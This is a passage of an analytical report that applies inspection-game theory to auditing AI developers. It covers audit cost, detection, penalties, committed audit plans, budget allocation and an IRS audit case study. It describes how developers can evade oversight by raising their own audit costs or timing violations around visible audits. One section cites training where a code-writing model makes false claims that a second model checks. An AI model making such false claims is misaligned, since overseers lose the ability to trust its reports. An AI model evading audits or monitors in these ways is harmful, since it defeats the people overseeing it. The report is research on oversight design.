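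The analysis so far assumes that the auditor can pay for every worthwhile audit. If an audit costs 10, auditing a quarter of releases costs an average of 2.5 per release. An auditor with a budget of only 1 per release can audit a tenth of releases. The developer then gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average by violating, so it always violates. If an audit cost 2, the same budget would be ample because it would cover half the releases. When the budget limits how many releases the auditor can audit, a higher cost does lower the audit rate, and it can remove deterrence entirely.

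An auditor in this position would find a violation in every audit and so would look very successful. A high rate of findings can therefore be a sign that developers don't expect to be caught.

Graetz and colleagues also found that a binding budget led every calculating taxpayer to cheat, but they attributed this largely to allowing only two levels of income. In a version where income could take any value in a range, taxpayers chose how much to hide. A tight budget made them hide more, but compliance did not suddenly collapse. A developer that can cut its safety testing by a little or a lot may be more like the taxpayers in that version.

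### When audits miss violations

So far every audit has caught whatever violation was there. Suppose instead that an audit catches a violation with probability *d*. Violating now costs the developer *f* only when an audit happens and succeeds, with probability *pd*, so *pd* takes the place of *p* in the developer's calculation. An audit brings the auditor *vdr* on average instead of *vr*. The equilibrium rates become

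*p* = *g*/(*d*(*g* + *f*)) and *v* = *c*/(*dr*).

If audits in the example catch half of violations, then at an audit cost of 2, the audit rate doubles to 0.5 and the violation rate doubles to 0.2.

If *d* is less than *g*/(*g* + *f*), which is 0.25 in the example, the formula gives an audit rate above 1, so even auditing every release does not deter the developer. If audits catch only a fifth of violations, a developer that faces an audit of every release still gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average by violating. Each audit costs the auditor 2 and brings in 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so the auditor would keep auditing every release and the developer would keep violating.

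Weak access can push *d* below this limit. If tests through an interface catch fewer than a quarter of violations, spending more on the same kind of audit will not deter this developer, but giving the auditor access to the model's parameters might.

Running costs also affect *d*. If the auditor spends enough to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a rare fault in GPT-6.1 Sol, the same amount gives it slightly less than a 50 per cent chance in GPT-6 Astra, which costs more to run. With the payoffs used here, the auditor would have to spend that amount on each of about 26 per cent of Sol's releases to deter a violation, and on each of about 52 per cent of Astra's.

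### Harsher penalties

Raising the penalty does not reduce violations in the basic game, so a regulator cannot use it to make up for a low audit rate when audits are expensive. Raising *f* from 3 to 9 lowers the audit rate from 0.25 to 0.1, but the violation rate stays at *c*/*r* because its formula does not include *f*. The heavier penalty would deter the developer if the auditor kept auditing at the old rate. But once the developer complies, audits find nothing, and the auditor cuts back until violating is as attractive as before.

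*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this result well known among political scientists. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to how drivers behave. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for analysing the driver's choice as if the police, like the rain, did not respond. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), he concluded that a government that wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police. In the audit game, that means lowering *c* or raising *r*.

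Critics questioned whether such a simple game could support such a general claim. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued for a game in which the two sides meet repeatedly. This objection matters for AI because the same few auditors and developers deal with each other for years, and an auditor could respond to one violation by scrutinizing later releases much more closely. Tsebelis replied in *Penalty and Crime* (1993) that the result also held in a game where each side is unsure about the other and in one with more than two strategies.

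The result depends on what the auditor values. Graetz and colleagues found that higher fines reduce cheating when the tax agency counts fines as revenue, because a larger fine makes each successful audit worth more to the agency. If the agency instead cares only about how much hidden income it finds, fines have no effect on cheating in their model. Non-profits and government institutes that test AI models don't depend on fines for revenue, so a higher penalty would reduce violations in this way only if it made them value finding a violation more.

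Penalties also matter when the budget binds. The auditor who can afford to check only a tenth of releases at a cost of 10 does not deter the developer when *f* is 3. If *f* rises to 19, the audit rate needed for deterrence falls from 0.25 to 0.05, which is within the budget, and the probability of a violation drops from 1 to 0.5. Audits that catch a fifth of violations can't deter a developer that stands to lose 3, but they can deter one that stands to lose 9 if the auditor checks at least half of its releases. Tsebelis's result is therefore least relevant when auditors want to do more than they can afford, which is the situation this report is mainly about.

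### Announcing the audit rate

The outcome improves greatly if the auditor can announce an audit rate and keep to it. Maschler (1966) introduced this idea in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. He pointed out that an inspector can openly announce a plan, but a party that has promised to obey the rules can hardly announce that it intends to break them.

In the example, the auditor announces an audit rate of 0.26, which the developer now takes as fixed. Violating would give the developer an expected payoff of 0.74 × 1 − 0.26 × 3 = −0.04, so it complies. Violations fall from 10 or 50 per cent to zero with almost no increase in auditing.

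An auditor that values only the violations it catches loses by committing, because it pays to audit about a quarter of releases and finds no violations. Commitment does help if the auditor also counts the harm from violations it misses. If each missed violation does harm of 20 that an audit would have prevented, then without commitment the auditor's average loss from harm and audit costs together is 2 when an audit costs 2, and 10 when it costs 10. With commitment, the loss falls to about a quarter of the audit cost, or 0.5 and 2.5.

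The difference matters most for very costly audits, which can be well worth doing to deter violations even when their likely findings don't justify the cost. If an audit costs 25, an auditor who weighs each audit by what it is likely to find will do none and will suffer the full harm of 20. An auditor committed to a rate of about 0.25 spends 6.25 on average and suffers no harm. In this example, commitment remains worthwhile until a single audit costs about 80, four times the harm from one violation.

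A harsher penalty also becomes useful. If *f* is 9, an audit rate just above 0.1 makes the developer comply, so the auditor gets the same compliance for less than half the money.

The promise is hard to keep because, once the developer complies, every audit costs money and finds nothing, so the auditor is tempted to skip audits. Graetz and colleagues left announced policies out of their model for this reason, calling them "empty threats" that taxpayers would see through. An AI auditor might face pressure from a donor who asks why it spent half a million dollars on a model and found no fault. A developer that expects the auditor to give in will behave as if there had been no announcement.

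Developers can also exploit an audit plan if they can see when the audits happen. Von Stengel builds on a game of Dresher's in which the inspector has a limited number of visits and the other party can count them. Suppose there are four periods and one visit, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from one successful violation. The inspector should use the visit in the first period with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second period, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. An inspector who commits to this schedule gets compliance only while the visit remains unused. The visit comes before the last period with probability 3/5, and the other party can then violate safely in the remaining periods. Developers have the same opportunity if they can see that an AI auditor has spent its budget for the year.

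The auditor therefore does best to announce the rate and keep the dates secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds and an auditor that checks four of them. When the firm knew which four, it reported honestly in those rounds and overstated the figure by five percentage points in the others, so the auditor found no discrepancy. This strategy stopped working when the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret.

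### How well the game fits AI developers

The game needs a rule that the developer can knowingly break. Some AI rules meet this condition, such as the right under European and Chinese law to have one's personal data deleted. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Governing AI Forgetting* that the companies Everalbum and Clearview AI kept data after people had asked them to delete it. Tests for dangerous capabilities seldom have such a clear standard. Without an agreed definition of failure, the developer can't work out whether it would gain from a violation, and the auditor can't put a value on catching one.

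Many AI faults are also accidents. A developer may not know that its new model can help someone break into a network. In Avenhaus and Krieger's terms, looking for such a fault is closer to quality control than to an inspection game. An audit can uncover the fault, but the prospect of an audit can't deter one the developer didn't choose. That prospect can influence the choices behind the fault, such as how thoroughly the developer tests before release, so the game fits best if the violation is a lack of care.

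Deterrence also requires a penalty. A data protection authority can impose a fine, while a voluntary audit may only damage the developer's reputation or delay a release. The audit rate needed for deterrence rises steeply as the penalty shrinks. If *f* is only a quarter of *g*, the auditor must check 80 per cent of releases, even with perfect detection. If *f* is zero, the developer loses nothing by attempting a violation, even if the auditor checks every release.

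The assumption that the developer weighs the odds of being caught is more plausible for a large AI company than for an ordinary taxpayer, because the company has lawyers, deals with few auditors and can see how they behave. Some of its staff may follow safety rules regardless of the odds, like the taxpayers who are always honest.

It is less plausible that both sides would settle at exactly the equilibrium rates. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game in which players who adjust their behaviour step by step don't generally converge to the equilibrium. Real auditors and developers might instead go through alternating periods of close scrutiny and neglect. Graetz and colleagues presented equilibrium as a guide to directions and tendencies. The claim that higher audit costs encourage violations is therefore safer than any number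 in the example.

### Recent games about AI audits

Lin and colleagues modelled a company that must remove a person's data from a trained model. Because retraining the model from scratch would be too expensive, the company uses an approximate method called machine unlearning and chooses how thoroughly to apply it. More thorough removal makes the model less accurate. The auditor runs several statistical tests, each of which may miss a failure. If any test detects one, the auditor fines the company and orders it to do the removal properly.

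In this game, the chance of detection depends on how badly the company behaves. When more people ask for deletion, thorough removal reduces accuracy more, so the company removes data less thoroughly. Its failures then become easier to detect, and the auditor can sometimes run fewer tests. Lin and colleagues consider this consistent with China recently reducing audits while deletion requests grew, though a government could have many other reasons to audit less.

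They also proved that the auditor gets a higher payoff by disclosing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret, which agrees with the older theory of commitment. In their experiments, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent and the company's by up to 75 per cent over an existing benchmark. The auditor's percentage gain is probably so large because its benchmark payoff was close to zero, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

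In Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, a company can make its audits less informative, a possibility the basic game leaves out. In one simulation, the company bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, so the auditor has to allow for more random error. At a reported rate of 40 per cent, the allowance grows from about 3 percentage points to nearly 10, so an overstatement of 5 points goes unnoticed. In terms of the game, the company has lowered *d*. But the benchmark assigns no payoffs to either side, so an audit in it has no cost.

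Agarwal and colleagues applied the game to training AI models, where one model writes computer code and another decides whether to send it for a closer check. Training rewards replace the gains and fines. The equilibrium violation rate is still *c*/*r* if a needless check carries no penalty beyond the usual *c* for checking. If it carries a further penalty *w*, perhaps because it casts doubt on good work, the rate becomes (*c* + *w*)/(*r* + *w*). With *c* = 2, *r* = 20 and *w* = 5, the further penalty raises the violation rate from 10 per cent to 28 per cent. Because the equilibrium is unstable, Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards throughout training, which reduced false claims about code by as much as 52 per cent in a small open-weight model.

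None of these three games lets audit cost differ between targets. Agarwal and colleagues' game comes closest, because the cost of a check can vary from one task to the next, but it has only one model to check. The auditor can neglect that model but has no cheaper one to audit instead, so these games can't show which of two developers would be audited less when the same budget has to cover both.

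## Dividing one audit budget among unequal developers

When one budget has to cover many developers, the auditor neglects those that offer it the least reward per dollar, and these aren't always the ones that cost the most to audit. Which developers it neglects therefore depends on how it measures success and on whether it can keep to a plan it has announced.

Arms control poses the same problem, because an agency with a fixed number of inspectors has to watch several states. *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) examines how an inspector should divide its effort among independent parties and how much effort it needs to deter them all. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2011) examines how to divide inspections rationally among the members of the nuclear non-proliferation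 treaty. *Determining all Nash equilibria in a (bi-linear) inspection game* (Deutsch, Golany and Rothblum, 2011) derives formulas for every equilibrium of a game between one agency and many parties.

Some of these models allow for unequal costs. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe one by Hohzaki in which each party has several facilities, each with its own inspection cost. The inspector first works out the best way to spend any given sum on one party, then divides the budget among the parties.

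### Ranking developers by reward per dollar

Suppose that each developer releases one system a year and that the auditor has an average budget of *B* a year, which it can spend only on audits. Auditing developer *i* costs *c*ᵢ, and catching a violation by that developer is worth *r*ᵢ to the auditor. As in the game with one developer, each developer gains by violating if its audit rate is below the threshold *g*/(*g* + *f*), and by complying if the rate is above it.

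If developer *i* violates with probability *v*ᵢ, a dollar spent on auditing it brings in *v*ᵢ*r*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ on average. Without any audits, every developer would violate, so the auditor does best to start with the developer that has the highest *r*/*c*. It audits that developer until the audit rate reaches the threshold. Auditing any more would deter the developer completely, and the audits would find no violations, so the auditor moves on to the developer with the next highest *r*/*c*, and so on until the budget runs out.

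Let λ be the value of *r*/*c* for the last developer that gets any money. In equilibrium:

- If *r*/*c* is above λ, the auditor audits at the threshold rate and the developer violates with probability λ*c*/*r*.
- If *r*/*c* equals λ, the auditor spends whatever is left. This is usually too little to reach the threshold, so the developer always violates.
- If *r*/*c* is below λ, the auditor never audits and the developer always violates.

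The violation rate is λ*c*/*r* because a dollar has to bring in the same amount wherever the auditor spends it. If it brought in more at one developer, the auditor would move money there. In the game with one developer, the rate was *c*/*r* because the auditor could keep any money it saved. Here a dollar is worth λ, the amount it would bring in at the end of the list.

A developer on the audit list therefore violates more often as its audit cost rises. Once the cost exceeds *r*/λ, the developer drops off the list and violates every time.

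### One budget and two measures of success

The following example has 27 systems, each from a different developer. The threshold rate is 0.25 for all of them, so deterring a developer costs on average a quarter of an audit's price per year.

| System | Number | Cost of an audit | Harm from a violation | Yearly cost of deterring one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 5 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
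| Frontier | 2 | 100 | 300 | 25 |

If every developer violates, the total harm is 20 + 100 + 600 = 720, and the two frontier systems account for 83 per cent of it. The auditor has a budget of 15.

The first auditor counts the violations it finds, so *r* is 1 for every system. The reward per dollar is 1 for small systems, 0.1 for medium ones and 0.01 for frontier ones. The auditor spends 5 auditing the small systems at the threshold rate and the remaining 10 auditing the medium systems at a rate of 0.2, which is too low to deter their developers. Nothing is left for the frontier systems. The small developers violate 10 per cent of the time, because λ is 0.1, and all the others violate every time. The harm is 2 + 100 + 600 = 702.

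This auditor could afford to deter four of the five medium developers, at 2.5 each, but the arrangement would not last, because the auditor would gain by moving its money to the fifth. The fifth developer would violate every time, and audits of the other four would find no violations.

Now suppose the auditor values each violation by its harm. The reward per dollar becomes 1 for small systems, 2 for medium ones and 3 for frontier ones, which reverses the ranking. The auditor spends its whole budget of 15 on the two frontier systems, but this pays for an audit rate of only 15/200, or 0.075. That rate deters no developer, and the harm is 720, as it would be without an auditor.

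On average, the auditor that counts harm catches violations worth 45 in harm a year, against 20.5 for the auditor that counts violations. If the audit comes before release and the developer has to fix the fault, the auditor that counts harm also leaves slightly less harm, 675 against 681.5. But if the damage is already done by the time of the audit, it leaves more, 720 against 702. Most of the harm remains in either case, because the budget of 15 is small compared with what it would cost to deter the frontier developers.

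An auditor rewarded for each completed audit would spend its whole budget on small systems. It could audit each of them at a rate of 0.75, so all 20 would comply and the harm would be 700. This is slightly less harm than with an auditor rewarded for violations, because the first auditor has no reason to stop when it finds none.

The number of findings can also fall as the budget grows. With a budget just under 5, the auditor that counts violations can't reach the threshold for the small systems, so all of them violate and it finds almost five violations a year. With a budget of 15, it finds only 1.5 because the small developers now mostly comply. A donor who judged the auditor by its findings would think the extra money had made it worse.

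In *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in a game with one violator and several sites. In their numerical example, an inspector with a budget of 5 would turn down any increase that left the budget below 7.5, because its own payoff would fall. The violator's payoff never rises with the inspector's budget, so the extra money is still useful for enforcement.

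### An auditor that can commit

Suppose now that the auditor wants to minimise harm and can commit to a published set of audit rates. Also assume that a developer complies if its audit rate equals its threshold, though in practice the auditor would set the rate slightly higher. With a budget of 15, the auditor spends 12.5 to deter the five medium developers and the remaining 2.5 to deter ten of the small ones. This prevents harm of 110 and leaves harm of 610.

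This is much better than the 702 or 720 that the auditor gets without commitment. But the auditor still spends nothing on the frontier developer, only because the budget is too small. Deterring a frontier developer prevents the most harm per dollar (12, compared with 8 for a medium developer and 4 for a small one), but it costs 25 and the auditor has only 15. Spending less would not partly deter the developer, because one that gains by violating when the audit rate is zero also gains when the rate is 0.15.

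The auditor's choices therefore change abruptly as its budget grows:

| Budget | Developers deterred | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 medium, 10 small | 610 |
| 17.5 | 5 medium, 20 small | 600 |
| 25 | 1 frontier | 420 |
| 42.5 | 1 frontier, 5 medium, 20 small | 300 |
| 50 | 2 frontier | 120 |
| 67.5 | All | 0 |

A budget of 17.5 is enough to deter all the small and medium developers, and extra money deters nobody else until the budget reaches 25. At 25 the auditor can deter one frontier developer, but only by abandoning the 25 small and medium developers, which all begin to violate. This is worthwhile because it prevents harm of 300 instead of 120. At 50 the auditor again drops the smaller developers, this time to deter the second frontier developer.

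Relative to preventable harm, the committed auditor neglects the frontier at a budget of 15 and the small and medium systems at a budget of 25. Both allocations are the best use of the money, so neglect is not always the auditor's mistake. At 15, the remedy would be a bigger budget or cheaper audits, since spreading the same money differently would lead to more harm.

The jumps would be less sharp if developers could skip only part of their safety testing, just as the taxpayers could choose how much income to hide. An audit rate of 0.15 would then deter some skipping, and the auditor might start spending on the frontier before its budget reached 25.

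Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 helps the committed auditor a great deal. The threshold rate falls to 0.1, so a budget of 15 is enough to deter one frontier developer, which takes 10, and all five medium ones, which take 5 in total. Harm drops from 610 to 320. The auditor that counts harm but can't commit gains nothing, because its rate of 0.075 on each frontier system is still below the threshold.

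Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, proved a related result for an agency that checks claims for benefits or credit. If the agency commits to its audit rates and pays for each audit, a harsher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes it worse off. They assumed that claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency, so the result doesn't depend on claimants choosing a favorable one.

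### The smallest budget that deters

Deterring one developer costs at least

*c* × *g*/(*d*(*g* + *f*))

a year, where *d* is the chance that an audit catches a violation. For a frontier developer in the example this is 25 if audits catch everything and 50 if they catch half. If they catch less than a quarter, no budget is enough.

Summing over all developers gives the budget needed to deter everyone, which is 67.5 in the example. The formula for several sites in Deutsch and colleagues reduces to the same sum in these terms. The two frontier systems account for 50 of the 67.5, or 74 per cent. Halving the cost of each frontier audit would therefore save the auditor 25, while making every other audit free would save only 17.5.

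These figures are averages, but the cost of auditing a frontier system varies from year to year. An auditor can cover the small systems by choosing five of the 20 at random every year, which always costs 5. Auditing one frontier system at a rate of 0.25 costs nothing in most years and 100 in the others. An auditor that receives 25 a year and has to return what it doesn't spend can never pay for that audit, even though its budget matches the average cost.

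*Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* examines this gap between the audit rate an auditor wants and the money it must set aside. Different sampling plans can produce the same audit probability but require the auditor to set aside different sums. When there are many parties to inspect, random sampling with a limit on the total is nearly as good as any other plan. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) found that a fixed number of audits and a price per audit lead to the same results only as the number of parties grows large. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, far fewer than these results require, so the auditor would have to save across years or share costs with other auditors.

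Saving also creates the opportunity that von Stengel described, because developers can see when the auditor has no inspections left. If an auditor saves for four years and then audits one of the two frontier developers, both know they won't be audited for a while.

A game played over many years is also harder to analyse when the budget is small. In Pausang's *Nash equilibria in a multiple stage inspection game*, the solution for one round could be extended to several only when the budget exceeded the total needed to bring every party to its target level of inspection. The equilibria given here for smaller budgets are therefore best read as describing a single round.

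### Deep audits of a few or shallow audits of all

So far each audit has had a fixed price, but an auditor can also choose how much to spend on each audit. Avenhaus and Kilgour studied this choice for two parties when inspections can miss violations. The inspector should spread its effort over both parties if each extra dollar adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, but should choose one at random and concentrate on it if each extra dollar adds more.

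In the UK institute's hacking tests, each further gain in success required twice as many tokens, so the computing part of an AI audit has diminishing returns. Access, however, yields nothing until it is fully paid for. If a frontier audit costs 100, and 60 of that goes to negotiating a contract and learning to use the developer's systems, then spending 50 on each of two developers reveals nothing about either. Spending 100 on one of them, chosen at random, gives each an even chance of a full audit.

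This suggests spreading effort where access is easy and standard, such as for models anyone can download, and concentrating it where access takes long preparation. It also counts against a rule that every developer get equal attention. Avenhaus and Kilgour concluded that fixing the division of effort in advance can be very inefficient.

### When the violator picks the least guarded target

In the example, any number of developers can violate the rules at once, but some violators need only one target. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and a company with many products may cut corners on just one of them. Theorists model such opponents with security games, in which a defender guards several targets and an attacker chooses one.

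*Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on passenger planes. US airlines flew 27,000 domestic flights a day, far more than the service could cover. The service, as defender, commits to a probability of guarding each flight. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, but doesn't know which flights have an officer on a given day. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other responds.

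*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adapted the model to audits, such as a hospital checking whether its employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The auditor also chooses how severely to punish, and harsher punishment makes the workplace more fearful and less productive. Blocki and colleagues proved that, in the best plan with some punishment, the auditor audits each target the violator passes over just enough to make it exactly as attractive as the one the violator chooses, or leaves it alone if it is unattractive even without audits, because heavier auditing would waste money.

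The result is very different from the ranking by reward per dollar if a single company owns all 27 systems in the example and will violate on only one of them. Its gain is 1 and its penalty is 3 whichever system it chooses. The company would choose the system with the lowest audit rate, so the auditor gives all of them the same rate. One audit of every system would cost 270, so a budget of 15 buys a rate of 15/270, or about 0.056. The frontier systems receive 74 per cent of the money because they are expensive to audit.

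If the company gains more from violating on some systems, the auditor concentrates on those. Suppose the company's gain equals the harm, which is 1 for a small system, 20 for a medium one and 300 for a frontier one, and the penalty is three times the gain. The auditor spends its whole budget of 15 on the frontier systems, and the company still earns 210 on average by violating there. It could earn at most 20 anywhere else, so it doesn't violate on the small and medium systems even though nobody audits them. When violators act independently, by contrast, an unaudited developer always violates.

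In the general solution in Deutsch and colleagues, the inspector starts with the site where the violator gains most and adds others in descending order of gain. The cost of inspecting a site affects how much of the budget it uses, but not its place in the order. In their example with seven sites and gains from 30 down to 7, the inspector watches only the first site until the budget reaches 5, and needs 122 to deter violations at every site.

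The auditor's measure of success still matters if the company can't see the audit plan. In the version with equal gains, the company chooses its target at random, and the auditor must get the same return per dollar from every system it audits. If the auditor counts violations, returns are equal only when the company violates more often on the systems that are expensive to audit. Each frontier system then has a 37 per cent chance of being the target, and the expected harm is about 226. If the auditor counts harm, the chance is 1.4 per cent and the expected harm is about 12. The audit rates are the same in both cases. The chance is lower in the second because an auditor that values frontier violations highly needs to find fewer of them to make the audits worthwhile.

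The ability to commit matters less against this kind of opponent. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved that in a large class of security games, the best policy for a defender who commits is also an equilibrium policy for one who doesn't. The defender can therefore use it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. The result may not hold when the attacker can strike several targets at once, and in their experiments it failed in a relatively large share of those games. The twenty-seven independent developers in the main example resemble such an attacker, which is why commitment changed the allocation so much there.

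Real auditors also can't shift resources as freely as a single budget implies. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to auditors with several teams, each able to audit only some targets. An AI institute's biologists can't take over its hacking tests, so a system may go unexamined because the right team is busy, even if the institute has money left.

### What this means for the six-step argument

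The argument that costly systems go unaudited depends on auditors choosing systems by yield per dollar. Auditors choose this way when they can't commit to a plan in advance and face independent developers. An auditor that can commit chooses by how much harm it can deter within its budget, and an auditor facing a single opponent chooses based on that opponent's opportunities.

The next step is that costly systems yield less per dollar. This always holds for an auditor that counts violations, but for one that counts harm, it depends on the figures. In the example, a frontier system ranks first, but it would rank second if its harm were less than 200.

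Costly systems therefore go unaudited when the auditor counts violations, or when a committed auditor has less than 25 to spend, but not when the auditor counts harm. Yet with a budget of 15, the frontier developers violate every time under all three auditors. The theory better supports the modified claim that, when developers act independently, a small budget fails to deter the developers of costly systems whatever the auditor's aim, and that the aim determines whether those systems are audited.

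Evidence that auditors often examine frontier models would count against the original claim, but it would not be reassuring if the audit rate was still below the threshold needed to deter the developers.

### Raising one's own audit cost

The discussion so far has assumed that audit costs are fixed, but a developer can raise the cost of its own audit. It can delay contracts, limit the number of queries, supply documents in an awkward form or insist on testing at its own offices. If the auditor ranks developers by *r*/*c*, a developer that raises its cost enough falls below the cut-off and is not audited.

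Economists who study law enforcement call this kind of spending avoidance. It reduces the chance of punishment without making the violation any less harmful. The idea also appears in inspection games. Kolokoltsov and colleagues mention one in which a smuggler can pay to avoid capture.

In the game, a developer would pay at most *g*, its whole gain from violating, to escape audits. A developer that violates earns *g* without audits and *g* − *p*(*g* + *f*) on average at an audit rate of *p*, so escaping is worth *p*(*g* + *f*). This value reaches *g* at the threshold rate and can't go higher, because the developer could always comply instead.

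The auditor that counts harm spreads its budget of 15 over two frontier systems, auditing each at a rate of 0.075. Escaping audit is worth 0.075 × 4 = 0.3 to each developer, and it takes very little obstruction. If one developer raises its audit cost from 100 to 101, its harm per dollar falls from 3 to 2.97, and the auditor moves all its money to the other. The other developer's audit rate doubles to 0.15, which gives it a reason to raise its own audit cost. The two could keep raising their costs in turn until an audit of either cost more than 150, when the medium systems would offer a better return.

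The committed auditor is vulnerable too. Its budget of 25 is just enough to deter one frontier developer. If both frontier developers raise their audit costs by 1 per cent, to 101, deterring either one costs 25.25, which the auditor can't afford. It has to go back to the small and medium systems, and the harm rises from 420 to 600, which undoes most of the benefit. Such a small increase is enough here because the example leaves no slack in the budget, but any auditor that can barely afford its most expensive target is exposed in this way.

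Harsher penalties can make avoidance worse. With a penalty of 9, the rate of 0.075 is still too low to deter the frontier developers, but escaping is now worth 0.075 × 10 = 0.75 instead of 0.3. The higher penalty increases what they would spend on obstruction without preventing any violations. Penalties work well when there are enough audits to reach the threshold, but can be wasteful otherwise.

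In this model, only a developer that intends to violate the rules gains from escaping an audit. An honest developer would save itself some trouble, but it has no penalty to avoid. Obstruction could therefore be evidence about a developer's intentions, if the auditor could distinguish it from ordinary commercial caution.

### What would count as evidence of this in AI

A high audit cost is not by itself evidence that a developer is avoiding audits. Frontier models are expensive for everyone to run, including their developers, and companies have good reasons to protect their parameters from theft. Closed access isn't sufficient evidence either, since companies kept models private for commercial reasons before anyone proposed to audit them.

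Stricter terms for auditors than for customers would be stronger evidence that a developer is avoiding audits. A developer might sell unlimited queries to businesses but limit them for evaluators, or let a large client keep its data private but refuse a tester the same arrangement. The data-retention rule that kept ARC Prize Foundation from running its private puzzles on Claude Fable 5 made an audit harder, but it would suggest avoidance only if Anthropic waived the rule for comparable customers.

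Timing would also help. If developers tightened access soon after a government introduced penalties, and only where those penalties applied, the change would be hard to explain by security or running costs. Researchers could then compare developers. If the theory is right, those with the most to hide obstruct audits the most, so violations should later be discovered more often at developers that had been expensive to audit. Researchers would have to allow for auditors having examined those developers less.

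Finally, obstruction counts as avoidance in the game only if the auditor responds by auditing a different developer. The best evidence would be records of audits that evaluators planned, priced and then dropped, but evaluators seldom publish such records.

At present, a developer can avoid a voluntary audit by refusing access, with few consequences. It doesn't need subtler methods, so their absence now would not show that developers will cooperate once audits are compulsory. Some developers have made themselves cheaper to audit by giving METR free use of their models. We would expect this from companies that are confident of the result or would lose little from a bad one.

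## How US tax audits are chosen and what the choices cost

As its budget shrank in the 2010s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cut audits of rich people more than audits of poor people. It defended its many audits of low-income workers as the best use of its staff. Those audits looked better largely because the IRS used a cheaper method for them. When economists compared audits of the same kind, an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brought in more than twice as much as one spent auditing people below the median.

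### Audits by post and in person

In a correspondence audit, an examiner writes to ask a taxpayer for documents supporting one or a few items on the return. In an in-person audit, the taxpayer visits an IRS office or an agent comes to the taxpayer's home or business, and the agent may go through receipts, bank records and company books. Of the roughly 626,000 audits of individuals that the IRS closed in the 2022 budget year, 85 per cent were correspondence audits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* (2023).

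Many postal audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit paid through the tax system to working people on low incomes. A claimant's children have to meet tests of age, relationship and residence, and the IRS estimated that about half of claims contained an error. In 2018 the IRS audited about 380,000 claimants by post, which made up 39 per cent of all its audits. The next year, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the IRS audited the working poor at about the same rate as the richest 1 per cent. Senator Ron Wyden asked the head of the IRS, Charles Rettig, for a plan to fix this. Rettig replied that there would be no plan until Congress restored the agency's funding, and his report called the postal audits of claimants "the most efficient use of available IRS examination resources".

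The IRS reported that an audit by mail cost it about $150. Auditing someone who claimed a tax credit took five hours on average, while auditing someone with an income of $10 million or more took between 61 and 251 hours. Examiners who do audits by mail don't need accounting skills, but a complex return needs a revenue agent, who takes two to three years to train. The IRS therefore couldn't simply move staff from auditing poor taxpayers to auditing rich ones.

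The IRS had also lost a larger share of the staff who meet taxpayers than of those who work by mail. Between 2010 and April 2019, the number of revenue agents fell by 24 per cent, officers who interview people at IRS offices by 59 per cent, and examiners who work by mail by 16 per cent. From 2017 to 2018, audit coverage of people with incomes of at least $10 million fell from 15.6 to 8.1 per cent, while coverage of credit claims stayed at 1.2 per cent.

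Counting audits makes the imbalance look larger than it was. Examiners who work by mail did all the credit audits, but they made up only 12 per cent of the examining staff and also handled other issues. *Tax Compliance*, McTigue's (2022) testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes 6 per cent of the tax gap to errors in the credit. The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. Measured against its share of that gap, the credit therefore received at most twice its share of staff, compared with six times its share of audits.

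### Audit rates over the 2010s

The IRS audited about 0.9 per cent of individual returns for 2010 and 0.3 per cent for 2019. The Congressional Research Service reports that the rate fell by 66 per cent for people with incomes above $5 million and by 57 per cent for those below $25,000. IRS officials told GAO that high-income audits fell most because they were complicated and the agency no longer had enough people to do them.

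Rich people still faced more audits than most others. McTigue's figures also show how much extra tax the auditors recommended:

| Income | Share of 2019 returns audited | Extra tax per audit, 2021 | Extra tax per hour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 0.40% | $5,169 | $2,120 |
| $25,000 to $200,000 | 0.17% | $6,565 | $1,030 |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 0.17% | $18,263 | $880 |
| $500,000 to $5 million | 0.53% to 1.02% | $46,881 | $1,390 |
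| $5 million or more | 2.35% | $284,810 | $4,880 |
| Credit claimants (also counted above) | 0.77% | $4,955 | $3,130 |

The audit rates follow the yield per hour more closely than the yield per audit. An audit of someone earning between $200,000 and $500,000 brought in more than three times as much as an audit of someone earning under $25,000, but took so long that it yielded less than half as much per hour. The IRS audited the higher-income group less than half as often. The group that was most expensive to audit had the highest yield per hour and the highest audit rate, so a high audit cost did not by itself stop the IRS from auditing people.

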